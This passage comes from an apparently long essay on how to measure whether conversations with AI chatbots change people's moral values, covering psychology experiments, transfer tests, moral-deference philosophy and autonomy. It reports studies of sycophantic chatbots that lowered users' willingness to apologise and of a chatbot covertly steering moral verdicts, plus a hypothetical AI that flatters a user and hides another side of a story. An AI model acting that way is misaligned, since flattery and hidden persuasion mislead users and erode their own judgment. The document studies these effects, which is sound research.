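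Psychologists have two classic explanations. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by observing what they say and do, much as an outsider would. Dan reads his own sentence about integrity and concludes that integrity must matter to him. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and may change their beliefs to relieve the discomfort. A death penalty supporter who has posted an AI-written sentence calling it cruel can't take the sentence back, but can reduce the conflict by becoming less supportive of the death penalty.

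The theories differ on who should change most. Self-perception should most affect people without a firm opinion, who have little else from which to infer their views. Dissonance requires an opinion that the text contradicts. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, which they take as support for a behaviour-based explanation such as self-perception. But people who accept many suggestions may have agreed with the AI from the start, and dissonance could also explain why those who had disagreed changed their minds.

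A better test would measure opinions a week before the writing task and give some people another explanation for any discomfort, for example by telling them that flickering suggestions make many users tense. In the experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people who could blame a pill for their pounding hearts put up with more electric shock. If dissonance changes writers' opinions, those who can blame the flicker for their unease should change their opinions less. If writers are only inferring their opinions from what they wrote, the flicker should make no difference.

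Neither theory easily explains why people who accepted no suggestions also moved towards the AI's position, unless they expressed its ideas in their own words. The suggestions may have brought certain considerations to mind. In that case, the change could fade as quickly as the shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues found.

### Tracing the words back to the chat

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether people reuse what an AI has told them. Participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice on it. The researchers compared each person's advice with the chatbot's messages from that person's own chat and from someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. They included the other person's chat because two texts about the same job offer will share many words whether or not one influenced the other.

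For each comparison, they ignored common words such as "the" and calculated:

overlap = distinct words in the advice that the chatbot also used / distinct words in the advice

Suppose someone's advice contains 50 distinct words. The chatbot used 20 of them in that person's own chat and 17 in the other chat. The overlap is 0.40 for their own chat and 0.34 for the other, a difference of 0.06.

The actual differences averaged 0.065 for ChatGPT, 0.068 for Claude and 0.052 for Gemini, or about three extra words in every fifty. The advice was also closer in meaning to the person's own chat. The longest run of words people shared with their chatbot averaged about one and a half words, again leaving out common words, so they did not copy whole sentences.

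This method detects only influence that was specific to one conversation, so it can miss a great deal. Each model gave very similar replies to everyone who discussed the same dilemma. If a chatbot tells everyone to think about career prospects, and everyone then writes about them, the advice will match both chats equally well and the difference will be zero.

Some of the remaining overlap may not be influence, because people's questions shape the chatbot's replies. If someone asks whether the partner might feel resentful, the chatbot will discuss resentment, and the person may then use the word in their advice. This would look like the chatbot's influence even though the person raised resentment first. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly choosing a consideration for the chatbot to raise, such as resentment or the cost of moving. If people write more about whichever one it raised,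 their questions can't explain the difference.

Overlap also can't show that a borrowed reason affected what someone thinks. Rahman and colleagues found that people who reused more of their chatbot's language did not reliably change their value priorities more than people who reused less. With 150 people in the chatbot groups, the study could have missed a weak link, but the result is a reason not to treat borrowed words as a sign of changed values.

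### Asking for reasons before and after, without the AI

Asking people for their reasons before the chat is a simpler way to find out which reasons were already their own. Dan would explain his verdict in writing, talk to the AI and later explain it again. He should write both explanations without the AI, with no suggestions on the screen and no chat to copy from. Raters who don't know which text came first could list the considerations in each. If Dan wrote only about family at first and only about integrity afterwards, his stated justification has changed.

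Some people would change their explanations even without the AI's influence, because they had more time to think or were bored of repeating themselves. A comparison group should therefore talk to the AI about something else between the two explanations. Randomly varying which reason the AI offers would also help. If people start to mention whichever reason they heard, such as integrity or gratitude, the extra thinking time can't explain the difference between the groups.

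Asking people to explain their views before they use AI may also protect them from the influence researchers want to measure. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for an opinion before the writing task because stating one might have made people feel committed to it. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI so that he knows the "seed" of the idea is his. A study could test this by asking only half of its participants to explain their views beforehand. If the AI's reasons appear less often in that half's later explanations than in the other half's, explaining first made a difference.

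### Taking the stated reason away

Comparing Dan's two explanations can show that his words have changed, but not what his real reason is. The definition of an operative reason suggests a more direct test, which is to take the reason away and see whether his verdict changes. This could be called a *reason-refutation test*.

When someone justifies a verdict with a factual claim, a researcher can refute the claim and see whether the verdict changes. If a seller says she is keeping her promise because her uncle can't afford another laptop, the researcher can add that a colleague has just given him one. If her verdict stays the same, his need for a laptop was probably not her real reason. As with corrections of false claims, the researcher can tell other sellers something irrelevant, such as that the uncle has just bought a new desk, to check whether people take any new information as a hint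 to change their verdict.

Nobody can refute integrity in this way, but a researcher can change the case so that integrity is no longer a reason to favour the uncle. The table shows what would happen if Dan were still moved only by family, and if integrity had replaced family as his reason.

| Version of the case | If family moves him | If integrity moves him |
|---|---|---|
| He promised the laptop to his uncle | Sells to his uncle | Sells to his uncle |
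| He promised it to a stranger | Sells online | Keeps the promise |
| His uncle asked for it, but he promised nothing | Sells to his uncle | Sells online |

The original case can't distinguish the two, however well Dan explains himself. In the other versions, his verdict shows which reason he acts on.

To find out whether the AI made the difference, researchers would need to run the test on people who talked to it about integrity and people who had an unrelated chat. If removing the promise lowers support for selling to the uncle by 4 points in both groups, the AI has not made integrity count for more, even if the first group mentions it twice as often. If support falls by 4 points after the unrelated chat but by 12 after the conversation about integrity, the AI has made the promise matter more to people's verdicts.

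A verdict that doesn't change is harder to interpret. Dan might have a second reason that is enough on its own, such as wanting to keep the peace at family dinners. He may also stick to his answer to seem consistent, as many people did in the experiments by Stanley and colleagues. Or, like Haidt's dumbfounded participants, he may keep his verdict without being able to give a reason for it. Researchers can reduce the pressure to be consistent by randomly assigning each person one version of the case, so that nobody has to contradict an earlier answer. However, comparing these groups would only show which reasons influence people's verdicts overall, so researchers still wouldn't know which one influences Dan's.

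## Checking whether the change lasts, spreads to new cases and reaches conduct

Suppose concern for integrity really did change Dan's verdict on the day he talked to the AI. A month later he may be thinking only of family again, or he may still praise integrity but break a promise that has become inconvenient. To show that the AI changed his values, researchers would need to find that the change outlasts the conversation and affects how he judges cases the AI never discussed. They would also want to know whether it affects what he does.

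### Compliance, identification and internalisation

Lyu and colleagues describe lasting change in terms the psychologist Herbert Kelman introduced in the 1950s. He wanted to separate temporary, superficial changes from lasting ones that become part of a person's beliefs and values. His later account of the model, *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), distinguishes three ways of accepting influence.

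- **Compliance:** people go along with someone to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. The new behaviour appears only when that person can observe it, directly or indirectly. Eva complied with what she thought the researcher wanted.
- **Identification:** people adopt a view because it belongs to a relationship that matters to how they see themselves, as a student may adopt a mentor's opinions. They believe it even in private, but it guides them only when the relationship is on their mind.
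- **Internalisation:** people accept a view because it fits their own values. It then guides them whenever those values are relevant, whether or not they think of the person it came from.

Kelman tested the model in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would supposedly see their answers to the first. The second only reminded them of the speaker, and the third involved neither the reminder nor the speaker seeing their answers. The powerful speaker's influence appeared only on the first questionnaire, the attractive speaker's on the first two, and the credible speaker's on all three.

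On this account, people internalise a view because it fits values they already have, so someone could internalise an AI's verdict on the laptop without changing their values.

### Why a repeated answer proves little

A view can last without being internalised, even if internalised views last. In the two-week follow-ups by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues, people judged the same cases again, so they may have repeated their earlier answers from memory or to seem consistent.

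Lyu and colleagues support their choice of a two-week gap with research on fictional stories and marketing, where people have no earlier moral verdicts of their own to remember. The repeated dilemmas would also have reminded people of the AI they had discussed them with, so by Kelman's criteria the result could reflect identification. Clara could even keep deferring to the AI for years if all she remembers is that it told her to sell online.

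A change that fades need not have been compliance either. Someone can be sincerely persuaded on Monday and hear a better argument on Friday.

### A ladder of harder tests

To rule out memory and consistency as explanations, researchers need a *transfer test*, which checks whether a change appears in cases the AI never discussed. The table lists five tests, from weakest to most demanding, for a seller whom an AI has persuaded to take promises more seriously.

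| Test | Example | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| The same case later | The laptop and the uncle again | She remembers her answer or wants to be consistent |
| A reworded case | A camera promised to an aunt | She recognises the story and repeats her answer |
| A new case under the same principle | She has agreed to water a neighbour's plants, then gets a concert ticket | She has learned which answer the AI or the researcher favours |
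| Another domain | A city wants to cancel pensions it promised to its workers | She dislikes change, or has different beliefs about the facts |
| A costly choice | She has agreed to return for a follow-up survey, but another survey at the same time pays more | She wants to please the researcher, or doesn't need the money |

Kelman found some transfer in a 1960 experiment on a new programme of science teaching. Some participants learned how the programme would promote personal responsibility, while others learned which groups supported and opposed it. Afterwards, the first group had more flexible and complex attitudes and applied them more readily to other issues.

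A study could measure how far a change spreads to new cases by randomly choosing 10 of 20 dilemmas for each person to discuss with an AI, then testing all 20 two weeks later. Suppose approval of the harmful act is 20 percentage points higher in the discussed dilemmas, and 5 points higher in the others, than among people who had an unrelated chat. A quarter of the change has then spread to new cases. The other 15 points depend on having discussed the dilemma, whether because people remember their answers or because the AI's argument fitted only that story.

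### Eleven policies the AI never discussed

The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues tested transfer to another domain. They randomly assigned Americans to discuss the 20 dilemmas with the rule-based AI, to discuss them with the outcome-based AI, or to judge them alone. The 274 people included in the analysis then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated each policy from 1 to 7 for how much they agreed with it and how likely they were to vote for it.

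Some of the policies would compel people to do things such as get vaccinated, donate their organs after death or serve in the army. Others would permit abortion, assisted dying or prostitution. The rest concerned quarantine, gun ownership, government surveillance, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. Participants could not copy an answer from the AI, and they could not easily infer a position on gun control, for example, from what it had said about runaway cars. Copying and compliance are therefore less plausible explanations here than in the first experiment.

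As before, each AI strengthened the inclination that matched its principles. People who had talked to the rule-based AI scored 0.63 units higher on D, the inclination to reject harm, than people who had judged the dilemmas alone. This time they also scored 0.60 lower on U, the inclination to favour the best outcome. People who had talked to the outcome-based AI scored 0.61 higher on U.

Lyu and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much these shifts had changed opinions on the policies. The rule-based AI, through its effect on D, lowered voting intentions for all 11 policies by between 0.22 and 0.50 points. It also lowered agreement with all of them except the death penalty. The outcome-based AI had no significant effect through U on opinions of any policy.

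The eleven results in the same direction are weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be, because every estimate depends on the same effect of the AI on D. For abortion, the analysis multiplies that effect by the difference in voting intention per unit of D, which gives about 0.63 × (−0.8) = −0.50. As in other mediation analyses, random assignment does not make the −0.8 a causal estimate.

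The main text reports only these indirect effects, not the groups' average ratings of the policies. The conversation could have lowered support through D but raised it in some other way, leaving no overall difference between the groups.

Everyone rated the policies in the same session as the dilemmas, so the experiment can't show whether any effect on policy opinions would have lasted.

#### Moral rules or a preference for the status quo

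Even if the rule-based AI turned people against the policies, it may not have done so by strengthening moral rules. No single rule seems to count against all 11. A rule against killing counts against the death penalty and, for many people, abortion, but hardly against restricting guns. A rule against interfering with people's bodies counts against compulsory vaccination, but in favour of letting women decide about abortion. People could be applying a different rule to each policy, but the clear similarity between the policies is that the researchers described them all as new.

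Lyu and colleagues expected this pattern. They argue that people with a higher D worry more about taking part in something wrong. Voting for a new policy feels more like taking part than keeping the old one does. The pattern could reflect a moral concern, but it could equally reflect the general preference for inaction that the CNI model separates from moral norms. It could also reflect a habit of answering no, since a high D comes from repeatedly calling harmful acts inappropriate.

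Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by changing the question, telling some participants that their state has no death penalty and others that it does.

| Question | Rule against killing | Preference for the status quo | Habit of saying no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a state without the death penalty introduce it? | No | No | No |
| Should a state with the death penalty abolish it? | Yes | No | No |
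| Should a state with the death penalty keep its law as it is? | No | Yes | No |

The experiment asked only questions like the one in the first row, to which all three explanations predict the same answer.

#### Why the outcome-based AI may have seemed to have no effect

The outcome-based AI's lack of effect is also ambiguous. Lyu and colleagues point out that people who care more about outcomes may still disagree about what the outcomes will be. In the simple model of support used earlier, suppose the AI raises everyone's weight on lives from 2 to 3. Someone who thinks a gun ban would save three lives becomes 3 points more favourable. Someone who thinks it would lead to three more deaths, because people could no longer defend themselves, becomes 3 points less favourable. The average of the two stays the same, although both now care more about saving lives.

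Researchers could test whether the AI made outcomes matter more to people by asking them what they expect each policy to do, or by telling them its effects. If it did, their support for a policy should depend more closely on the number of lives at stake.

### Willingness to apologise

Experiments on flattering chatbots come closer to measuring conduct than surveys of voting intentions do, because they concern people's own quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and affirm them too readily. The experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States.

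In a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

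In the experiment on real conflicts, people who had talked to the affirming AI were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, and more convinced that they had been in the right. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, willingness to make amends was 28% and 21% lower. People in the real conflicts knew the other person and had their own memories of what happened, but the designs also differed in other ways. The imagined conflicts came from online posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and participants read a single reply.

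Cheng and colleagues also looked at the messages participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflicts. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Writing an apology is closer to conduct than answering a survey question, but the participants were writing to fictional people.

None of the experiments had a neutral AI for comparison, so the gap may come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that thought about the conflict without AI would avoid this problem.

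We also don't know whether anyone in the live experiment went on to apologise. Researchers could offer to send the other person a message at the end of the session, or ask participants two weeks later what happened. With permission, they could also ask the other person, who has less reason to remember an apology that didn't happen.

### Choices with real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* describes a choice with real consequences. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some first talked it over with an AI, some talked with another person, and some decided without a conversation.

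| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.8 |
| Another person | £28.3 |
| None | £30.4 |

These differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment does not rule out a modest effect. Compared with getting no advice, talking to the AI could plausibly have lowered donations by £10 or raised them by £1.

The researchers had not told the AI to argue for anything, so the study also did not test moral persuasion. In 87% of conversations the AI affirmed what the person was inclined to do. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.7 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. An AI that argued for giving everything away might have had a larger effect, or might have annoyed people.

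Advice can change conduct when it favors one option. The same paper cites an experiment by Leib and colleagues with real payoffs, in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. People may find such advice easy to follow because it gives them an excuse to do what earns them more.

There is less evidence that AI can persuade people to make sacrifices. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short appeals for different charities and let them divide a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, appeals by GPT-4.5 attracted slightly more money than appeals by human writers. But everyone saw both kinds, so the extra money may have come from other charities' shares rather than from what participants would have kept, and the experiments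 don't show that AI made anyone more generous. Caffier and colleagues also cite a preprint by White and colleagues in which people donated more after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after one on an unrelated topic. That comparison is more useful here because it measures what people gave without the AI's appeal.

### What students bought after an ethics class

Research on ethics teaching offers a good model for measuring conduct over a longer period. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes in California. About half read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film about it. The others did the same for the ethics of charitable giving. Cokelet and Singer predicted that the meat class would lead students to buy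 less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

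The students did not know that anyone would look at their receipts, so they had no reason to skip a burger to please the researchers. Nothing at the till reminded them of the study either. Kelman expected only internalised views to show under much the same conditions.

The experiment had weaknesses. The teaching assistants chose their topics, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, so students may have followed their example rather than the argument. Assignment to the groups was only partly random. In a separate test, the researchers gave students a $10 voucher for one restaurant. In each group, only 10% of those who used it bought a vegetarian meal, but too few students used the vouchers for this to rule out an effect.

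*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), a follow-up, addressed some of these doubts. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and it rose significantly even among students whose teaching assistants had said that they ate meat. Receipts from 113 of the students showed that meat purchases fell from 51% to 42%, while purchases by 226 students outside the classes did not change.

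The effect seemed to last at least several weeks in the first experiment, but it may not be permanent. The follow-up paper describes a study by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

#### Conduct can change without the opinion

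In the first experiment, students' opinions about the ethics of meat were only weakly related to how much of it they bought. The correlation was −0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2% of the differences in purchases between students. Even a stated plan to choose other food correlated with purchases at only −0.22. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have bought less meat because the class disgusted them or made going without meat seem normal. Others may have disapproved of factory farming all along and only now decided to act.

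A change in conduct therefore doesn't prove a change in values, even though it is at the top of the ladder. If a chatbot persuaded people to eat less meat, researchers would still need the earlier tests to find out why.

Researchers could easily adapt the design by randomly assigning students to discuss either meat or charity with an AI and, with permission to use their purchase records, comparing what they buy over the following months. They would need many purchases. For the follow-up, Schwitzgebel and colleagues calculated that about 6,800 purchases by 243 students would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in meat purchases from 28% to 25%, but they ended up with 2,828 purchases by the students in the classes.

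### When conduct stays the same

If such a study found that people's opinions had changed but their purchases had not, the new opinions could still be sincere, and not just what people thought the researchers wanted to hear. Kelman notes that internalised behaviour "does not always prevail" against competing values and the demands of the situation. A student may sincerely object to factory farming and still eat a burger because she is late for class.

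The gap between moral judgment and conduct can be wide even among professional ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on matters such as giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. Philosophers were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it about as often. Few people would conclude that these philosophers don't mean what they write. People also often fail to apply what they learn in class to similar situations outside it, even in basic physics and mathematics.

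The link between opinion and conduct can be so weak that a small study has almost no chance of finding an effect. The meat class shifted opinions by 0.35 standard deviations. If changed opinions were the only reason students bought less meat, and the correlation of −0.13 measured how strongly opinions affect purchases, the expected change in purchases would be:

0.35 × (−0.13) = −0.05 standard deviations

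Detecting a difference that small would take more than 6,000 people in each group. The true link may be stronger, since a single question and a few receipts are imperfect measures of a person's opinion and diet. But a study of AI advice with 150 people per group and one decision each could easily miss a real change in values.

Before anyone talks to the AI, researchers can check whether people who hold the value more strongly already behave differently in the test. Suppose 80% of people who care a lot about promises return for a badly paid survey as promised, compared with 40% of people who care little. If people in the second group answer like the first after talking to the AI, but still return only 40% of the time, researchers have reason to doubt their new answers. If both groups return equally often from the start, researchers can't use the survey to detect a change in how much people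 value promises.

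## Judging whether the change was the person's own

Suppose Bilal and a woman called Farah both care less about promises to relatives after a month of talking to an AI. The tests so far give the same results for both of them. The change has lasted, it extends to cases the AI never mentioned, and they now refuse favours they would once have done. Farah grew up in a family where nobody could say no to an uncle, and her AI asked why an uncle's wishes should always come before hers. Bilal's AI flattered him and avoided anything that might make him think of his uncle's disappointment.

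Farah and Bilal could get identical scores, because the tests measure how much people's views have changed. Yet many people would say that Farah had grown and that the AI had led Bilal astray. Whether the new view is their own depends on what makes a verdict or a value someone's own, which philosophers disagree about. For verdicts, the debate is largely about *epistemic autonomy*, a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs through their own assessment of reasons.

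### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Clara sold her laptop online because the AI told her to, without assessing any reasons. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks what is wrong with this kind of deference on moral questions. Most people would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend said so. Hills argues that the difficulty of finding a reliable adviser can't fully explain this difference, since people have the same grounds for doubting their own moral judgment.

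Her explanation, which she also defended in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that accepting a verdict on trust can give a person knowledge but rarely understanding. She thinks of understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, both in this case and in similar ones. People acquire these abilities through practice, as they learn to ride a bike, so an adviser usually can't pass them on by stating a verdict.

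Without understanding, Clara knows what to do about the laptop but not about the next promise. Hills also thinks her action is worth less morally, even if the verdict is correct. For example, a shopkeeper might give customers the right change only because someone told him to. He may sincerely want to do the right thing, but what makes it right, such as fairness to the customer, plays no part in his choice, whereas a virtuous person responds to such reasons directly.

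Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, focuses more on character. According to Hills's summary of his view, someone who learns on trust that they should help the needy may feel no urge to do so, and the belief may be unconnected to their other beliefs. Hills replies that people can also reach such isolated beliefs on their own, and that trusting someone may be a first step towards a view that fits the rest of one's life.

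Neither Hills nor Howell thinks that deference is always a mistake. Hills compares deferring to abstaining from alcohol. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop may be wiser not to start. Likewise, a person with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Howell accepts that deferring could be the right choice almost every time, but still thinks it would have been better to reach the same view without deferring.

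*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people with ordinary failings often have excellent reasons to defer to others on moral questions. Sliwa describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. The couple would have to cover any shortfall themselves, so they have an interest in deciding that it is fair. If they ask a friend and then think it over again, that interest may lead them to reject her answer, so they would do better to accept it without deliberating further.

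An adviser may also notice more than the person they advise. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, where practice teaches people to notice what others miss. Someone who grew up with many siblings, for example, may be quicker to spot unfairness.

Sliwa thinks the troubling examples of deference are troubling for reasons other than the deference itself. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he needs to ask. Since he doesn't know, phoning is the best thing he can do. Other people ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser later, which would be just as bad if the question had nothing to do with morality. As for moral worth, a person who seeks reliable advice because she wants to do right is already acting for a good reason. Sliwa says that worrying about whether she gets full credit is like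 worrying about whether a weak swimmer gets full credit for calling someone else to rescue the child.

*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) goes further and argues that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes a duty. *Moral Deference*, another version of the paper, argues that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. Suppose Clara gets a certain kind of hard case right 70% of the time, and an adviser gets it right 90% of the time. Deciding for herself gives Clara practice, but it triples the risk that she wrongs someone else, from 10% to 30%.

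Enoch agrees that something about deference is fishy. He connects this with the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment, which respond to particular wrongs. We want a friend to help us because we are in pain, not because they want to do whatever turns out to be right.

Hills and Enoch disagree less than they seem to, because Hills explains what a person loses by deferring and Enoch explains why deferring may be worth that loss. Enoch's argument is strongest when a mistake would seriously harm someone else and the adviser is clearly more reliable. For recurring decisions, such as decisions about what people owe their relatives, Hills's argument is strongest because understanding gained from one case will help with many others.

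### When the adviser is an AI

Sliwa's defence of deference applies only if the person has reason to think the adviser is reliable on the question. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to decide whether to eat meat by asking one trusted friend. Thoughtful people disagree about it, so another equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. This problem was more extreme in the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, because the same chatbot had argued for both sides.

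An AI may also fail to correct for bias. The couple's friend can correct for theirs because she doesn't share their interest in the money, but a sycophantic chatbot would probably tell them that asking for more is fair.

Landes and colleagues argue that people should not defer to language models at all, because these models produce text according to what is statistically likely and not out of concern for truth. People can still learn from the reasons a model gives, because they can assess those for themselves. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly trust it because someone has checked its readings. The trouble with AI moral advice is that nobody has a comparable way to check it. Landes and colleagues cite research in which people rated a model's advice as more thoughtful and correct than an expert's, but this may only mean that the advice was convincing.

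Sliwa would answer that people can't independently check their own moral judgment either. She thinks it is enough to have seen an adviser give sensible answers to related questions. By that standard, a chatbot could qualify on matters where most people agree, such as whether an email sounds rude. But people would have to pay attention to its record, and the British participants followed a chatbot that had just given them useless advice about as closely as one that had given them good advice. Even if Enoch is right that people should defer to a reliable AI, that doesn't justify deferring to whichever AI they happen to be using.

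Hills's argument doesn't depend on how reliable the adviser is. A flawless AI would still leave Clara unable to explain her verdict or handle the next case. It might even leave her worse off, since she could consult it about every decision and never practice making one herself.

Some philosophers have tried to design AI advisers that avoid these problems. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) proposed a system that would take a person's own principles, gather the relevant facts and work out which option fits those principles best. It would be impartial and consistent, but would not impose a morality of its own. They argue that it would enhance people's autonomy by freeing them from biases that stop them living by their own values.

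This would help the couple with the wedding, who already value fairness but apply it badly. But they would still be relying on the system to tell them what fairness requires. The proposal also assumes that people can tell the system what their principles are. At the start of the month, Farah would have entered obedience to her elders as her principle, and an adviser that followed it perfectly would have told her to keep obeying.

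Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, prefer an AI that helps people reason instead of giving them answers. It would ask what they mean by a word like "fair", point out gaps in their arguments and supply facts they had missed, but they would reach the verdict themselves. This looks like practice in the abilities that Hills describes. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that people can gain moral understanding from others when they work through a question together instead of simply deferring.

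But asking questions can also steer people. The chatbot in Hong Kong made its case largely through questions. The "thinking partner" that Rahman and colleagues tested was not supposed to favour any value, yet people's priorities still shifted after they talked to it. A Socratic AI may keep people from taking its verdicts on trust and still influence which considerations they think about. To judge that kind of influence, we need an account of when a person's values are their own.

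### When the AI has changed the values

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt noted that people have desires about their desires. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and struggles against it, while the other is glad to have it. The craving belongs to the second addict in a way it doesn't belong to the first. Frankfurt thought it doesn't matter how a person came to have a desire. If values work the same way, Bilal's weaker loyalty is his own as long as he endorses it on reflection, whatever caused it.

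Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) challenges the view that values are a person's own if she endorses them now. In his example, Beth is a talented philosopher who cares about other things besides work. Her dean wants her to be more productive, so he has experts secretly give her the values of her most industrious colleague while she sleeps. Beth wakes up wanting to do nothing but philosophy and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves. The colleague developed the same values over many years of making her own choices. If only present endorsement counts, the two women are equally autonomous, which is hard to believe. Mele argues that the experts bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't simply give up.

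John Christman's test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) also depends on how people acquired their values. The test is whether a person resisted the process that produced a desire, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must be able to think about the process reasonably clearly, without deceiving herself or being prevented from reflecting. Beth would surely have objected if she had woken up during the procedure, and Bilal might have objected if he had noticed how often the AI flattered him.

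*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Persuasion offers people reasons openly, and coercion limits their options, but in both cases they know what is going on and can respond to it. According to the paper, it matters whether the person noticed the influence because people can't decide whether to resist an influence they don't know about.

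The Hong Kong chatbot only partly fits this definition. It hid its aim, but many of the points it raised, such as whether someone could undo the harm, were relevant to the verdict. The participants knew what they were weighing, though not why the chatbot had brought it up. The definition is also hard to apply to the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, because apparently nobody was trying to cause it, and an influence can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it.

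Accounts based on history also have a problem, because nobody chose their first values. Parents praise and scold children long before the children can reflect on it. If influence that bypasses reflection always disqualified a value, Farah's old obedience would be no more her own than Bilal's new selfishness is his. Nora Ammann's essays on *The Value Change Problem* (2023) suggest a more useful standard, which is whether the process leaves people able to reflect on how their values develop and to change course. Farah's AI raised a question she can keep asking, including about the AI, whereas Bilal's made him less likely to hear from the people who might have changed his mind back.

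#### The changed standards do the judging

The main difficulty is that Bilal has to evaluate his new values with the mind he has now. If the AI made him care less about loyalty, he will not think he has lost much. Asking him to reflect more may not help, because the AI may also have changed what strikes him as a good reason.

Judging the change by his old values instead would solve this problem, because his earlier self would have objected to it. But Farah's earlier self would have objected too, and if every change needed the approval of a person's earlier self, nobody could grow out of a prejudice. The table shows the possible combinations.

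| | The later self approves | The later self disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| **The earlier self would have approved** | A student takes a class to learn to love classical music, and does | A shy man asks an AI to make him tougher, and later dislikes who he has become |
| **The earlier self would have objected** | Farah, Bilal and Beth | A woman lets an AI talk her out of trusting her friends, and later regrets it |

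Farah and Bilal are in the same cell, so no combination of the two verdicts can separate them.

The music student comes from Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018), which explains how people can take part in changing their own values. She doesn't yet appreciate the music, so she can't be acting on its full value. But she senses that she is missing something in it, and she works at hearing it. She may promise herself chocolate for listening to the end of a symphony. Callard thinks such a person is responsible for the values she ends up with, because she was working toward them all along. An AI could help with this as a teacher does. Bilal wasn't working toward new values when his changed. Farah may not have been either, at least until the AI asked its question, so aspiration can't account for every change that seems like growth.

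One partial solution is to judge the change by values that the AI left alone. Suppose Bilal still cares about honesty, and learns that the AI concealed his uncle's side of the story. He may reject his new view for that reason, even though he no longer cares about loyalty. This works best when the AI has changed one value quickly. If it has changed many over several years, the person may have few unchanged values left to judge by.

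Another approach is to ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, rather than which values. Someone might say that they welcome hard questions and new facts but not flattery. Their earlier self then judges the process, not the outcome, so they can still arrive at values that would have surprised them. Even this isn't neutral, since Farah might have said before the conversations that nobody should question what her elders want.

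### Looking for inauthentic judgments in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used AI models to classify the conversations. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic or their actions don't fit their values.

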